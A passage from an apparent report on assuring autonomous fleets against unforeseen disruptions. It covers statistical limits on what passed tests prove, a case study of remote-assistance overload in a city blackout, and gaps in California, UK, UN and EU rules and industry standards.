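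Testers should time each stage of recovery separately, because the stages can be far apart. They should record when the last van leaves the traffic lanes, when the emergency services learn of it, when every van is in place and charged, and when normal deliveries resume. According to Mass Transit, Waymo told San Francisco's mayor at 8:24 pm that all locations were clear, adding that they had been clear since before 7 pm and that staff had promised to inform him. For well over an hour, the city could have been sending people to deal with cars that had already gone.

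The van fleet would recover slowly even after the power returned. Suppose 240 vans are getting help or waiting for it at that point, and the others each return to one request every two hours. If every stopped van still needs an answer, the staff take about 50 minutes to clear the queue. If a van can cancel its request when it detects a working light, most of the queue disappears within a minute or two.

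A drill can easily be too gentle if staff know the date, arrive rested and keep the emergency plan open on their desks. It can also be too gentle if organisers spread the requests evenly, ask questions with obvious answers or give the fire brigade a special telephone number. For more realism, the company can start the drill near the end of a weekend shift, with some staff absent, and tell participants only the month. A safety team still has to know the exact time, and everyone needs an agreed phrase that signals a real emergency.

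A drill cannot cut a city's power or put 300 stalled vans in its streets, so the company also needs the simulation to estimate the full effect. The drill can provide more realistic inputs for the simulation. If staff under pressure take three minutes per answer instead of two, the wait in the citywide outage rises from 38 minutes to 62, and only 40 vans keep moving.

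## What a set of passed tests does and does not prove

Suppose the van company repairs the faults its tests uncovered, simulates 300 more disruptions and stays within all three loss limits every time. Its managers will ask how likely the decision system is to fail in service. There is a simple formula for working this out from a long run of passes, but whether it applies depends on where the tests came from.

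### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the system fails a test. If the tests are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

1. Set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

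By the rule of three, if a system passes all n tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 passes support the claim "below 1 per cent", and "below 1 in 10,000" needs about 30,000. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the claim "below 1 per cent" would then need roughly 470 tests.

The 95 per cent refers to the test procedure. If a system fails at least 1 per cent of the time, then at least 95 out of 100 runs of the 300-test set would include a failure. This does not mean that a system that passes all 300 tests has a 95 per cent chance of failing less than 1 per cent of the time. That chance also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

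The rule holds only if testers draw the tests at random from the conditions the system will meet, which the van company did not do. It extended earlier closures, combined them, removed functions and used a program to search for failures. Passing such hard tests is encouraging, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Testers can correct for a search like the one by Yang and colleagues if they know how much more often the program picked each scenario than it would occur in ordinary conditions. They don't have that figure for a disruption with no record.

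Random sampling from the record doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the company draws 30,000 days at random from its records, simulates them and passes them all. If 99 per cent of future days resemble the records, the limit for those days is 1 in 10,000. On the other 1 per cent, the system might fail every time. The overall limit is therefore

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.01 per cent

which is about a hundred times higher. A million more passes would lower it only to 1 per cent. Beyond a certain point, the company gains more from learning how large the unfamiliar share is than from running more familiar tests.

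### What driverless miles have shown

The best-known use of this arithmetic is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, which the same fleet would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years to record. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

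Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, objected on a mailing list in 2025 that Kalra and Paddock's 400-year estimate assumed only 100 cars. He said it would take 14 years with 100,000 cars driving an hour a day. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A regulator can see in hindsight that most airliners were safe, but at certification it has to determine whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

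The mileage has since grown more than two-hundredfold. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, including 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's lower figure, but that figure assumes no deaths and an unchanged system. Waymo pools results from all its software releases and says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes.

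The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, covered about 50 million miles with a different definition of a crash and found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police. Waymo's rate was 35 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's overall advantage looks real, though its size depends on what researchers count.

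Koopman (2025), also in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that every software update and every change in the surroundings could invalidate the evidence from past miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. A company that updates its software weekly could never collect 275 million miles on one version, so it has to argue that the old evidence is still relevant after each change.

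The crash rate also leaves out the main harm for this report's purposes. A Waymo car that stops in the road enters the company's comparison only if another vehicle hits it, so an ambulance stuck behind it for 40 minutes doesn't add to the crash count. Koopman similarly argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate safety dashboards can understate edge cases and traffic jams.

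### One blackout is one trial

Waymo's account of the December 2025 blackout cited 7,000 crossings of dark signals and more than 100 million miles of experience. The crossings all happened in one power cut, with one pool of remote staff and one version of the rule for requesting confirmation. If requests had stayed just below what the staff could handle, nearly all of the 829 cars in the area would have done well for the same reason. Counting them as 829 independent successes would have greatly overstated the evidence.

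Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If *m* results share a cause and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, they carry about as much information on the average failure rate as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent results. For 829 cars, this gives:

| Correlation between cars | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 829 |
| 0.01 | 89 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation between test results removes most of the evidence that the passed tests seem to provide. When the tests are meant to show whether the remote staff can cope with a citywide outage, the correlation is close to 1, because one queue delays every car.

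The right unit therefore depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know how often a car misjudges a dark junction can reasonably count crossings. Someone who wants to know whether the fleet jams the city has to count outages, and 100 million miles may contain very few of those. The 3/*n* approximation is too rough for such small numbers, but the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is easy to calculate:

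| Citywide outages passed without a breach | 95% limit on the chance of failing the next |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

If a city has an outage of this size once a decade, it would take almost 600 years to have 59 of them. Running the service in more cities helps if their outages are unrelated.

A simulator can generate 59 outages in an afternoon, but they all share its assumptions. If it assumes that staff take two minutes per answer when they really take three, all 59 results are wrong in the same direction. Running one outage 1,000 times with different random seeds still tests only one outage. The company learns more from varying the time of day, the area without power, traffic and staffing than from adding seeds.

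### Estimating how much is missing from the list

The size of the unfamiliar share, which matters so much to the overall limit, sounds impossible to estimate, since it concerns events nobody has seen. A method published in 1953 and known as Good–Turing estimation gets surprisingly far. Suppose the van company has logged 200 disruptions and sorted them by kind, and 14 of them are the only one of their kind. If somebody removes one disruption from the log at random, there is a 14 in 200 chance that nothing like it remains. It would have looked new to anyone who had seen only the other 199. The chance that the next disruption is of a new kind should be similar:

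number of kinds seen exactly once / number of disruptions = 14/200 = 7 per cent

If the company logged the 200 disruptions over 1,000 days, it had one every five days on average and should expect a new kind about every ten weeks. Software testers use the same estimate. For programs that test software by feeding it many generated inputs, *STADS* (2018) uses it to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal behaviour nobody has seen.

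With only 200 events, 7 per cent is a rough figure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ:

7 per cent + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/*n*)

For 95 per cent confidence and *n* = 200, the limit is 43 per cent. This is usually higher than necessary, because the limit has to hold for every possible pattern of kinds. Reducing the margin to 5 percentage points would take about 10,000 logged disruptions. The formula also assumes that the company fixed *n* in advance. If the company instead recalculates after every disruption and may stop once the result looks good, the corrected limit at *n* = 200 is about 60 per cent.

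The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind of disruption. Almost every disruption is new if the log separates "north bridge shut by flood on a Friday" from the same closure on a Thursday, and none is new if the only category is "road problem". *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the method to machine-learning systems in service, treats this choice as a key step and recommends categories that capture differences in reliability. For the fleet, that means grouping disruptions by mechanism and by what the vans have to do differently. The company should settle the categories before counting, because otherwise it could choose them to get the result it wants. *Blind-Spot Mass* also counts situations with too few examples to support a conclusion, which is useful because seeing a kind of disruption once is a poor reason to trust the system to handle it.

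Good–Turing estimation doesn't account for severity. A new type of roadworks sign and the loss of all four crossings each count as one new kind. The British flight-plan failure shows why severity matters. The system had processed more than 15 million plans, so the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 1 in 5 million. That limit may well have been correct, but a single failure still shut down the whole system.

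The estimate also assumes that future disruptions come from the same source as past ones. If the company switches to a new map supplier next month, the old log contains no errors of the kind that supplier makes, so the 7 per cent does not include them. The same problem arises with a larger fleet or a changed climate. A sensible company would apply the 7 per cent only while conditions stay the same, and restart the count for any part of the service that has changed.

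### When surprises have a heavy tail

The usual response to a surprise is to fix the problem and keep driving. Koopman (2018) uses two hypothetical fleets to explain why this may not work. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion test miles. The last row of the table adds the Good–Turing estimate.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
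| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after every fix | Very many, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise is new | Close to 0 | 99% |

In the right-hand column, fixing about a thousand faults makes the fleet hardly any safer. Koopman calls this a heavy-tailed distribution, and in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he warns that it could make a cycle of driving, failing and fixing unworkable. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, adds that a company may discover the tail only when it expands, because very rare events become visible in a fleet ten times the size.

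Real surprises may not be distributed like this. Koopman's numbers are an illustration, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. Waymo's low injury rate is also hard to reconcile with an unmanageable tail in everyday driving. In addition, one fix can cover thousands of kinds of surprise. For example, a van that stops for any large object in its lane does not need separate fixes for sofas, ladders and cows.

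Koopman's position largely accounts for this last point, since he wants systems that remain safe in situations nobody foresaw. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" but says companies need to get serious about its effectiveness. As the blackout showed, though, remote assistance works only if surprises don't affect every car at once.

A tester can use the log of surprises to tell which of the two columns fits a system, without settling the argument in general. If most surprises are repeats, fixing them is working. If nearly every surprise is still new after hundreds of them, the company should stop relying on individual fixes and put its effort into detection and fallbacks.

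### Starting from what testers already believe

The rule of three uses only the test results, although vans normally go on the road only after design reviews, simulations and experience of similar systems. Bayesian methods include such evidence as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to the prior. An assessor who chooses details of the prior for convenience can reach a dangerous conclusion.

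Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. The assessor might state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. If the required limit is *b*, the worst prior places the favourable belief exactly at ε and the rest just above *b*. After *n* passes, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

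θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

Suppose the van company needs a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and its engineers aimed for 1 in 100,000. The passes it needs for 95 per cent confidence are:

| Confidence in the engineering goal before testing | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The table's results depend on the engineers' prior confidence, so a sceptic could object that it just turns their opinion into a number. Confidence of 90 per cent reduces the number of tests required by about 22,000 compared with the rule of three, and that confidence may be no more than optimism. Strigini, who has worked on this problem for decades, concedes that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it, but he argues that this describes the real situation. An assessor who can't justify 90 per cent can use the method to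 work out how many more tests are needed, whereas a claim based on mileage alone leaves prior beliefs unstated.

The dependence is worse when failures come in runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that unless assessors start with enough confidence, a long series of passes can eventually lower it. This sounds absurd, but an example shows how it can happen. Imagine that the van company's system is one of two types:

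- The good type fails independently, once in 100,000 tests.
- The bad type fails ten times as often, but in bursts of 1,000, so a burst begins only once in 10 million tests.

The good type has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row, and the bad type has a 99 per cent chance. A clean record is therefore evidence for the bad type. If the company begins 90 per cent sure that it has the good type, its confidence should fall to 77 per cent after 100,000 passes and 32 per cent after 300,000.

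A fleet that drives perfectly until a blackout stops hundreds of cars resembles the bad type of system, whose failures cluster. Salako and Zhao found that observing a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence than observing none, because a few isolated failures suggest that failures don't cluster, which a perfect record can't show.

The level of detail in the log also matters. A fleet might record that its monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions without recording which were false alarms and which were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that conclusions from such data can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to be cautious. Recording the type of each failure when it happens is much easier than reconstructing it later.

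### Claims that survive

None of these methods can support the claim that the fleet will fail less than once in 10,000 days whatever happens. The company can defend narrower claims, which are often more useful to someone deciding whether to allow the service.

A claim can be conditional, such as "if power is lost over half the city, no junction is blocked for longer than five minutes". Its truth doesn't depend on how often the power fails or why, and testers can try to refute it directly. The earlier queue calculation, which gave stops of about 40 minutes, already refutes it. If the company then makes every van park after three minutes without a reply, it can test the claim again.

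The rule of three is useful again within such a condition, because testers can define the range of outages and sample from it at random. They might vary the hour, the blacked-out districts, the traffic and the number of staff on duty. If the claim holds in 300 such outages, it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of the outages in that range, assuming the simulator is right. The claim doesn't extend to a power cut that also takes down the mobile network, which the company has to state and test as a separate condition.

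A company can also limit the size of a loss. Suppose a separate program rejects any stock order above 500 units and any daily total above 2,000. The language-model agent that places the orders may misread a message in a way nobody has imagined, but it can't buy more than 2,000 units that day. Testers then have to establish that the limit works, which is far easier than anticipating every cause of a loss. They can test the limit with fault injection, and should check that no fault in the planner can switch it off.

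Limits on exposure cap how much is at stake at one time by restricting the number of vans, their hours or the streets they use. If the company runs only ten vans, no disruption can make it break its limit of ten vans stopped in traffic, and no test is needed to prove that. It could still break the ambulance limit, because one badly placed van can block a road.

Authorities sometimes limit deployment after an accident. In 2023, California's motor vehicle department asked Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, to halve its active fleet after a crash with a fire engine injured someone (Koopman, 2024). A company can also choose to start small. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys in stages to limit early risk and uses safe operation at each stage as evidence for moving to the next.

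Staged growth works well for failures that affect each van separately, but badly for shared resources, where the danger may appear only at full size. In the blackout example, 50 vans would keep about eight of the 12 remote staff busy, and few vans would wait long. The fleet could get through ten such blackouts and still jam the city in the eleventh, after growing to 300 vans. Before each expansion, the company therefore needs to test the remote staff, depots and emergency line under the load of the larger fleet.

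## What laws, regulators and standards require

California doesn't require a company to get new approval before it expands its driverless fleet, and most other laws and standards for automated vehicles concern a single vehicle.

Many rules only require a company to deal with a named danger that has already caused trouble. A rule can also cover unprecedented events, either by requiring the company to search for dangers that nobody has listed or by setting an outcome that it must achieve whatever the cause.

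### California's rules for driverless vehicles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission separately licenses robotaxi services. The DMV's current rules took effect on 28 April 2026. A maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The maker must also submit a safety case.

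Covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash is weak evidence of safety, because a car that crashes at the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles has an 83 per cent chance of doing so. Most of the argument for safety therefore has to come from the safety case, which is also where the rules come closest to addressing unlisted dangers. Under California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft, the maker's description of its testing "may include" how the tests cover "unknown unsafe scenarios", but it doesn't have to. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains several later edits to the definition of a safety case but mentions none to that sentence.

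California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the adopted text for commercial services, requires applicants to disclose the conditions in which their vehicles can't operate reliably, including weather, traffic and "other known domain constraints". Applicants must also describe how a vehicle reacts when it is outside its operational design domain. The first requirement covers only what the company already knows. The second is broader, but a company could meet it by describing what one car does, without considering what happens when 800 cars leave the domain together.

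Some other duties apply whatever causes the disruption. An applicant has to describe what its vehicles can do if the communication link fails or degrades, whether because of a cyberattack or a failed mobile mast. Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to certify how they will respond to emergency officials. The last column below lists problems a tester should check for.

| Duty | Time limit | What could still go wrong |
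|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency telephone line | 30 seconds | Staff neglect the cars' own requests to answer it |
| Answer an official who calls from beside the car | 30 seconds | The car has no network |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes | Cars receive the instruction but are stuck in traffic |
| Immobilise the car, move it as directed, or let an official move it | None stated | The battery is flat |

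The 30-second limits resemble the loss limits that testers should set for themselves. They have no exception for busy periods, so the 53 minutes that a San Francisco dispatcher spent on hold in December 2025 would now clearly breach them. But the company only has to certify that it has enough staff to meet the limits, and the deployment rules don't require a test with hundreds of cars requesting help at once.

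The rules also set no time limit for answering requests from the cars. Suppose the van company reserves two of its 12 remote staff for the emergency line during a citywide outage. The other ten can answer 300 requests an hour instead of 360, so the average time a van waits for an answer rises from 38 minutes to 48. The company would meet the legal limit for the emergency line, but its vans would block the streets for longer.

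The two-minute duty has a similar gap, because the time limit applies to sending the instruction and not to the cars leaving. An earlier draft would have prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until officials reopened it. After companies objected that this went beyond the underlying statute, the California DMV changed the definition so that a company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. A drill should therefore also measure when the last car gets out.

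### Which stopped cars count

Companies must now report immobilised vehicles every quarter, starting with July to September 2026. The January draft defines an immobilisation as a stop in an active travel lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. The California DMV's explanation of the final wording is consistent with that definition.

In the December blackout, people had to retrieve the car after only about 4 per cent of Waymo's long stops. The DMV's new reports would have left out nearly all the others, including any in which a car blocked a fire engine for half an hour and then drove off by itself. When the Public Utilities Commission asked about the blackout, it used a broader definition that covers stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help. The DMV's rules leave the commission's separate requirements unchanged, according to Inside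 Global Tech, so the two state agencies may publish very different figures for the same evening.

A definition based on retrieval lets officials check the company's reports against towing records, and the company doesn't have to judge whether each pause was necessary. But a fleet can improve its score by getting cars moving after 40 minutes instead of sending someone to retrieve them after 20. Reporting the total minutes that cars spent stopped in travel lanes would remove that incentive.

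### The freeway order of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars entered a closed construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. It also reports similar incidents on 18 May.

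Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, but the DMV did not need any to issue its order. The January draft defines an imminent hazard by the likelihood of a severe injury if operations continue while officials investigate. A company can request a hearing, which the DMV must arrange within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. Because the order bars driverless Waymos from freeways altogether, it also guards against freeway dangers that nobody has listed.

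The DMV's grounds for barring Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways are all known events. In June, Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures. The DMV said the November incident occurred "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". The last phrase could cover almost anything, but a company preparing its evidence will naturally start with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

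### Federal proposals, Britain and the United Nations

*Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards on 28 July 2026, three weeks after the Fourth of July jam, to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes and backing up intersections. All of these had already happened, but a ban on blocking emergency crews would apply whether the cause was a blackout, a firework display or something new, so it would cover more than a rule about dark traffic lights. A separate bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, is mainly intended to speed up deployment, but it would also set federal safety standards and strengthen the national road safety regulator, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

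Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to frame safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The human benchmark doesn't depend on a list of events, since careful drivers cope with many situations they were never taught about. It is less useful for failures that affect many vehicles at once, because human drivers don't all depend on the same small group of people for answers. The Act does require officials to consult affected emergency services and traffic authorities before permitting an automated passenger service, which gives those bodies a chance to raise the problem.

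United Nations vehicle rules have relied explicitly on foreseeability. Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since January 2021, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The broader UN rules of June 2026 centre on a safety case, but they require safety only within the operational design domain, which may not mention power cuts. UN rules adopted in June usually take effect the following January in the countries that apply them.

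### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main testing requirements to "high-risk" systems. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must also evaluate other risks that monitoring reveals once the system is in service. They therefore have to analyse an unforeseeable risk only after signs of it appear in the monitoring data. Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance.

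Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, and doesn't limit these to foreseeable ones. But "as possible" gives an inspector no figure to check, so a provider could argue that 40-minute stops were the best its system could achieve.

These duties miss many planning and routing systems altogether, because the Act classifies systems by their use.

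| System | High-risk? | Do Articles 9 and 15 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects a stopped lorry in a tunnel and closes the lane | Probably, as a safety component in road traffic management | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Software that assigns shifts according to drivers' past behaviour | Yes, under the heading of employment | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Driving software that is a safety component of a type-approved car | Yes | No, but future EU vehicle rules must take them into account |
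| Software that routes parcels or orders stock | Usually not | No |

The first two dates were originally in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them and moved the duties for AI in products with their own safety laws to 2 August 2028.

The last row matters most for the van company. Its dispatch software could jam the city by sending 300 vans to the same bridge, but managing a private fleet is probably not "management and operation" of road traffic in the Act's sense. The company's shift-assignment software could therefore face stricter duties than its dispatch software.

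### Standards that name the unknown

Industry standards go further than most laws, but they bind a company only if a regulator, customer or contract requires them. The most relevant is ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
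|---|---|---|
| Known | One dark traffic light, with remote staff free | A dark city, after December 2025 |
| Unknown | An odd event that nobody has listed but the vans would handle | At NATS, a repeated waypoint code with no exit point, before August 2023 |

The standard is meant to reduce the risk from both hazardous groups to an acceptable level. Engineers deal with known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones with methods such as randomised simulation and long road trials, and can then deal with any they find in the same way. A company that claims to follow ISO 21448 therefore has to look beyond its scenario catalogue. It still has to decide when it has searched enough, and the limits on what passed tests can prove still apply. The standard concentrates on how the vehicle performs, so a company could follow it carefully and never examine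 the size of its remote team.

ISO 34502 describes how to build and evaluate test scenarios for automated driving, concentrating on reasonably foreseeable ones to keep the task manageable. Its stated scope is motorways and similar limited-access roads. It does not cover the efficiency of traffic flow, so a fleet that blocked every lane without causing a collision would not be a concern under its method.

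UL 4600, an American standard whose development Koopman led, was first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and lists at length the topics the case must address. Companies must also monitor indicators that show whether the assumptions behind the case still hold in service. If Waymo's case assumed a certain number of confirmation requests an hour, an indicator tied to that number would have given a warning on the afternoon of the blackout, whatever the cause of the outage. UL 4600 sets no pass mark, so its value depends on how rigorously the assessor examines the case.

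### What finance requires

UK financial rules have required certain firms to run reverse stress tests since December 2010. A bank must "test its business plan to failure" by identifying a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assessing how likely they are. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high, the bank must take measures to prevent or reduce that risk.

This duty requires a bank to start by assuming it has failed and then look for scenarios that could cause this, so it can't report that nothing would make it fail. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, a provider that starts from foreseeable risks can stop once it finds that its system handles every risk on its list. The bank doesn't have to be able to survive every scenario it finds, which keeps the duty achievable.

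California's deployment rules and the AI Act contain no equivalent. Copying the bank rule exactly would not help much, because it protects the firm's survival, and a driverless-taxi company can block a city's traffic and stay in business. A version for fleets would set a limit on harm to the public in place of the failure of the business plan. The operator would have to identify the circumstances in which its vehicles would delay an ambulance by more than two minutes, estimate how likely they are, and show what it has done about them.

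An operator could still respond to a duty like this with a useless report, such as one saying that its fleet would fail only if an asteroid hit the city. The supervisor therefore needs enough expertise to reject an answer when a milder event would break the same limit.

### Where rules built on known events fall short

Regulators rightly learn from incidents, but problems arise when each remedy addresses only the incident that prompted it. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo recalled cars for passing stopped school buses, entering floodwater and driving into construction zones. These recalls could reflect a few faults or a heavy tail of rare ones. The November incursions into construction zones are concerning in either case, because Waymo had already issued a recall for that fault.

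Official statistics can also mislead. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported, alongside the ban, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but that accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in the previous year as the company added cars. Both can be true, because a fleet that drives five times as many miles with a 40 per cent lower crash rate per mile has three times as many crashes. A regulator who watches only the rate would see improvement while ambulance crews would meet more stopped cars every month, and neither crash figure includes blocked streets.

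Growth exposes another gap. Under the California DMV's deployment rules, seven kinds of change need approval:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restricted condition
- a new make or model
- different days or hours

A company has to apply and complete 25,000 more test miles to expand into one more suburb, but not to put ten times as many cars on the streets it already serves. Adding cars is the change most likely to overwhelm the remote staff. The DMV can cut a fleet after a problem appears, and the January draft suggests that a safety case may mention the expected fleet size, but a company can still add the cars without asking.

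It is also unclear who should stop a service when something new goes wrong. The DMV can restrict a permit immediately, but a state office may not know what is happening in San Francisco at 5 pm on a Saturday. City officials do know, and since July they have been able to order cars out of an area in an "emergency". The January draft defines this as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence". A power cut clearly qualifies, but a storm forecast for days arguably does not, at least until the streets flood. Before the late November storms, the city spent several days in talks with Waymo, but the company itself made the sensible decision to pause its service. The mayor said "we appreciate their decision", the Los Angeles Times reported.

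Several officials may also use the new power at once. The fire brigade could order cars out of a district while the police close its only open exit. Testers should send their fleet conflicting instructions like these to find out which one the cars follow and whether anybody notices the conflict.

### The case for foreseeability

There are serious arguments for limiting a company's duty to foreseeable events. If the duty covered every possible failure, no company could show that it had complied. Regulators would have to prohibit everything, ignore the duty, or enforce it only after disasters, when companies would learn what the law required too late to comply. It is also much easier for an inspector to check whether a company has tested 40 named scenarios than whether it has thought hard enough about unnamed ones. Finally, it seems unfair to punish people for failing to prevent something that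 nobody could have imagined.

"Foreseeable" also covers more than the events in the scenario catalogue. It normally means what a competent person in the company's position should have expected, whether or not the company did. By that standard, most failures in this report were foreseeable, and regulators who applied the word strictly would have had little need for a duty covering unknown events. On this view, the fault lies with companies and officials who treat the catalogue as the limit of what anyone could foresee.

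In English and Scottish negligence cases, liability can depend on what exactly had to be foreseeable, which is difficult to decide. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a paraffin lamp left by Post Office workers fell into an open manhole and exploded, burning a boy. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because a burn from the lamp was foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal found for the employer because a splash was foreseeable but the eruption was not.

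A driverless fleet could face the same argument. If a court describes the harm as cars blocking an ambulance, that harm is foreseeable today, and an unprecedented cause would not excuse the company. The company has a defence if the court describes the harm more narrowly, as cars blocking an ambulance because a faulty map update marked every bridge as shut. These cases concern compensation, and a regulator can avoid the uncertainty by writing the required outcome into the rule, as California did with its 30-second limits.

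A legal test of foreseeability can also discourage companies from looking for new dangers. If a company runs a reverse stress test and finds an alarming scenario, its report may later be used as evidence that it knew of the risk. A competitor that never looked can claim it was surprised, and a court would have to decide what it should have found. Making the search compulsory removes much of that advantage, because failing to search is then a breach in itself.

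A regulator could limit a compulsory search for disruptions by naming a few outcomes and requiring every operator to work back from each one to its possible causes, with a stated amount of effort. It could also require a new search whenever the fleet doubles. An inspector could check whether operators had met these requirements. Operators would not be to blame for a disruption that a competent search would have missed, provided that their vehicles still responded to the emergency services in time.

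## Evidence that would justify deployment

The van company now has reports from its planner tests, failure searches and drills. A regulator or board still needs a reason to believe that passing these tests means the service is safe. An assurance case sets out that reason in writing by stating a claim, listing the evidence, and giving the argument that connects the two. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a paper on checking such cases by computer, names two further parts. A side claim is an assumption or justification that supports the argument, and a defeater is a doubt about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

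*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater, or reason to doubt the claim, is that the air may be rougher higher up, which an accurate wind reading at ground level would not rule out. Passed tests leave the same kind of doubt until someone explains why passing them means the claim is true. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, treats building this argument as a separate task from collecting the evidence.

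### A case for the van fleet

The company's top claim is that no disruption, listed or not, pushes the fleet past its loss limits before the company can withdraw it. The fleet counts as withdrawn when every van is out of the traffic lanes and someone else has taken charge of its urgent medicines, even if the vans aren't back at the depot.

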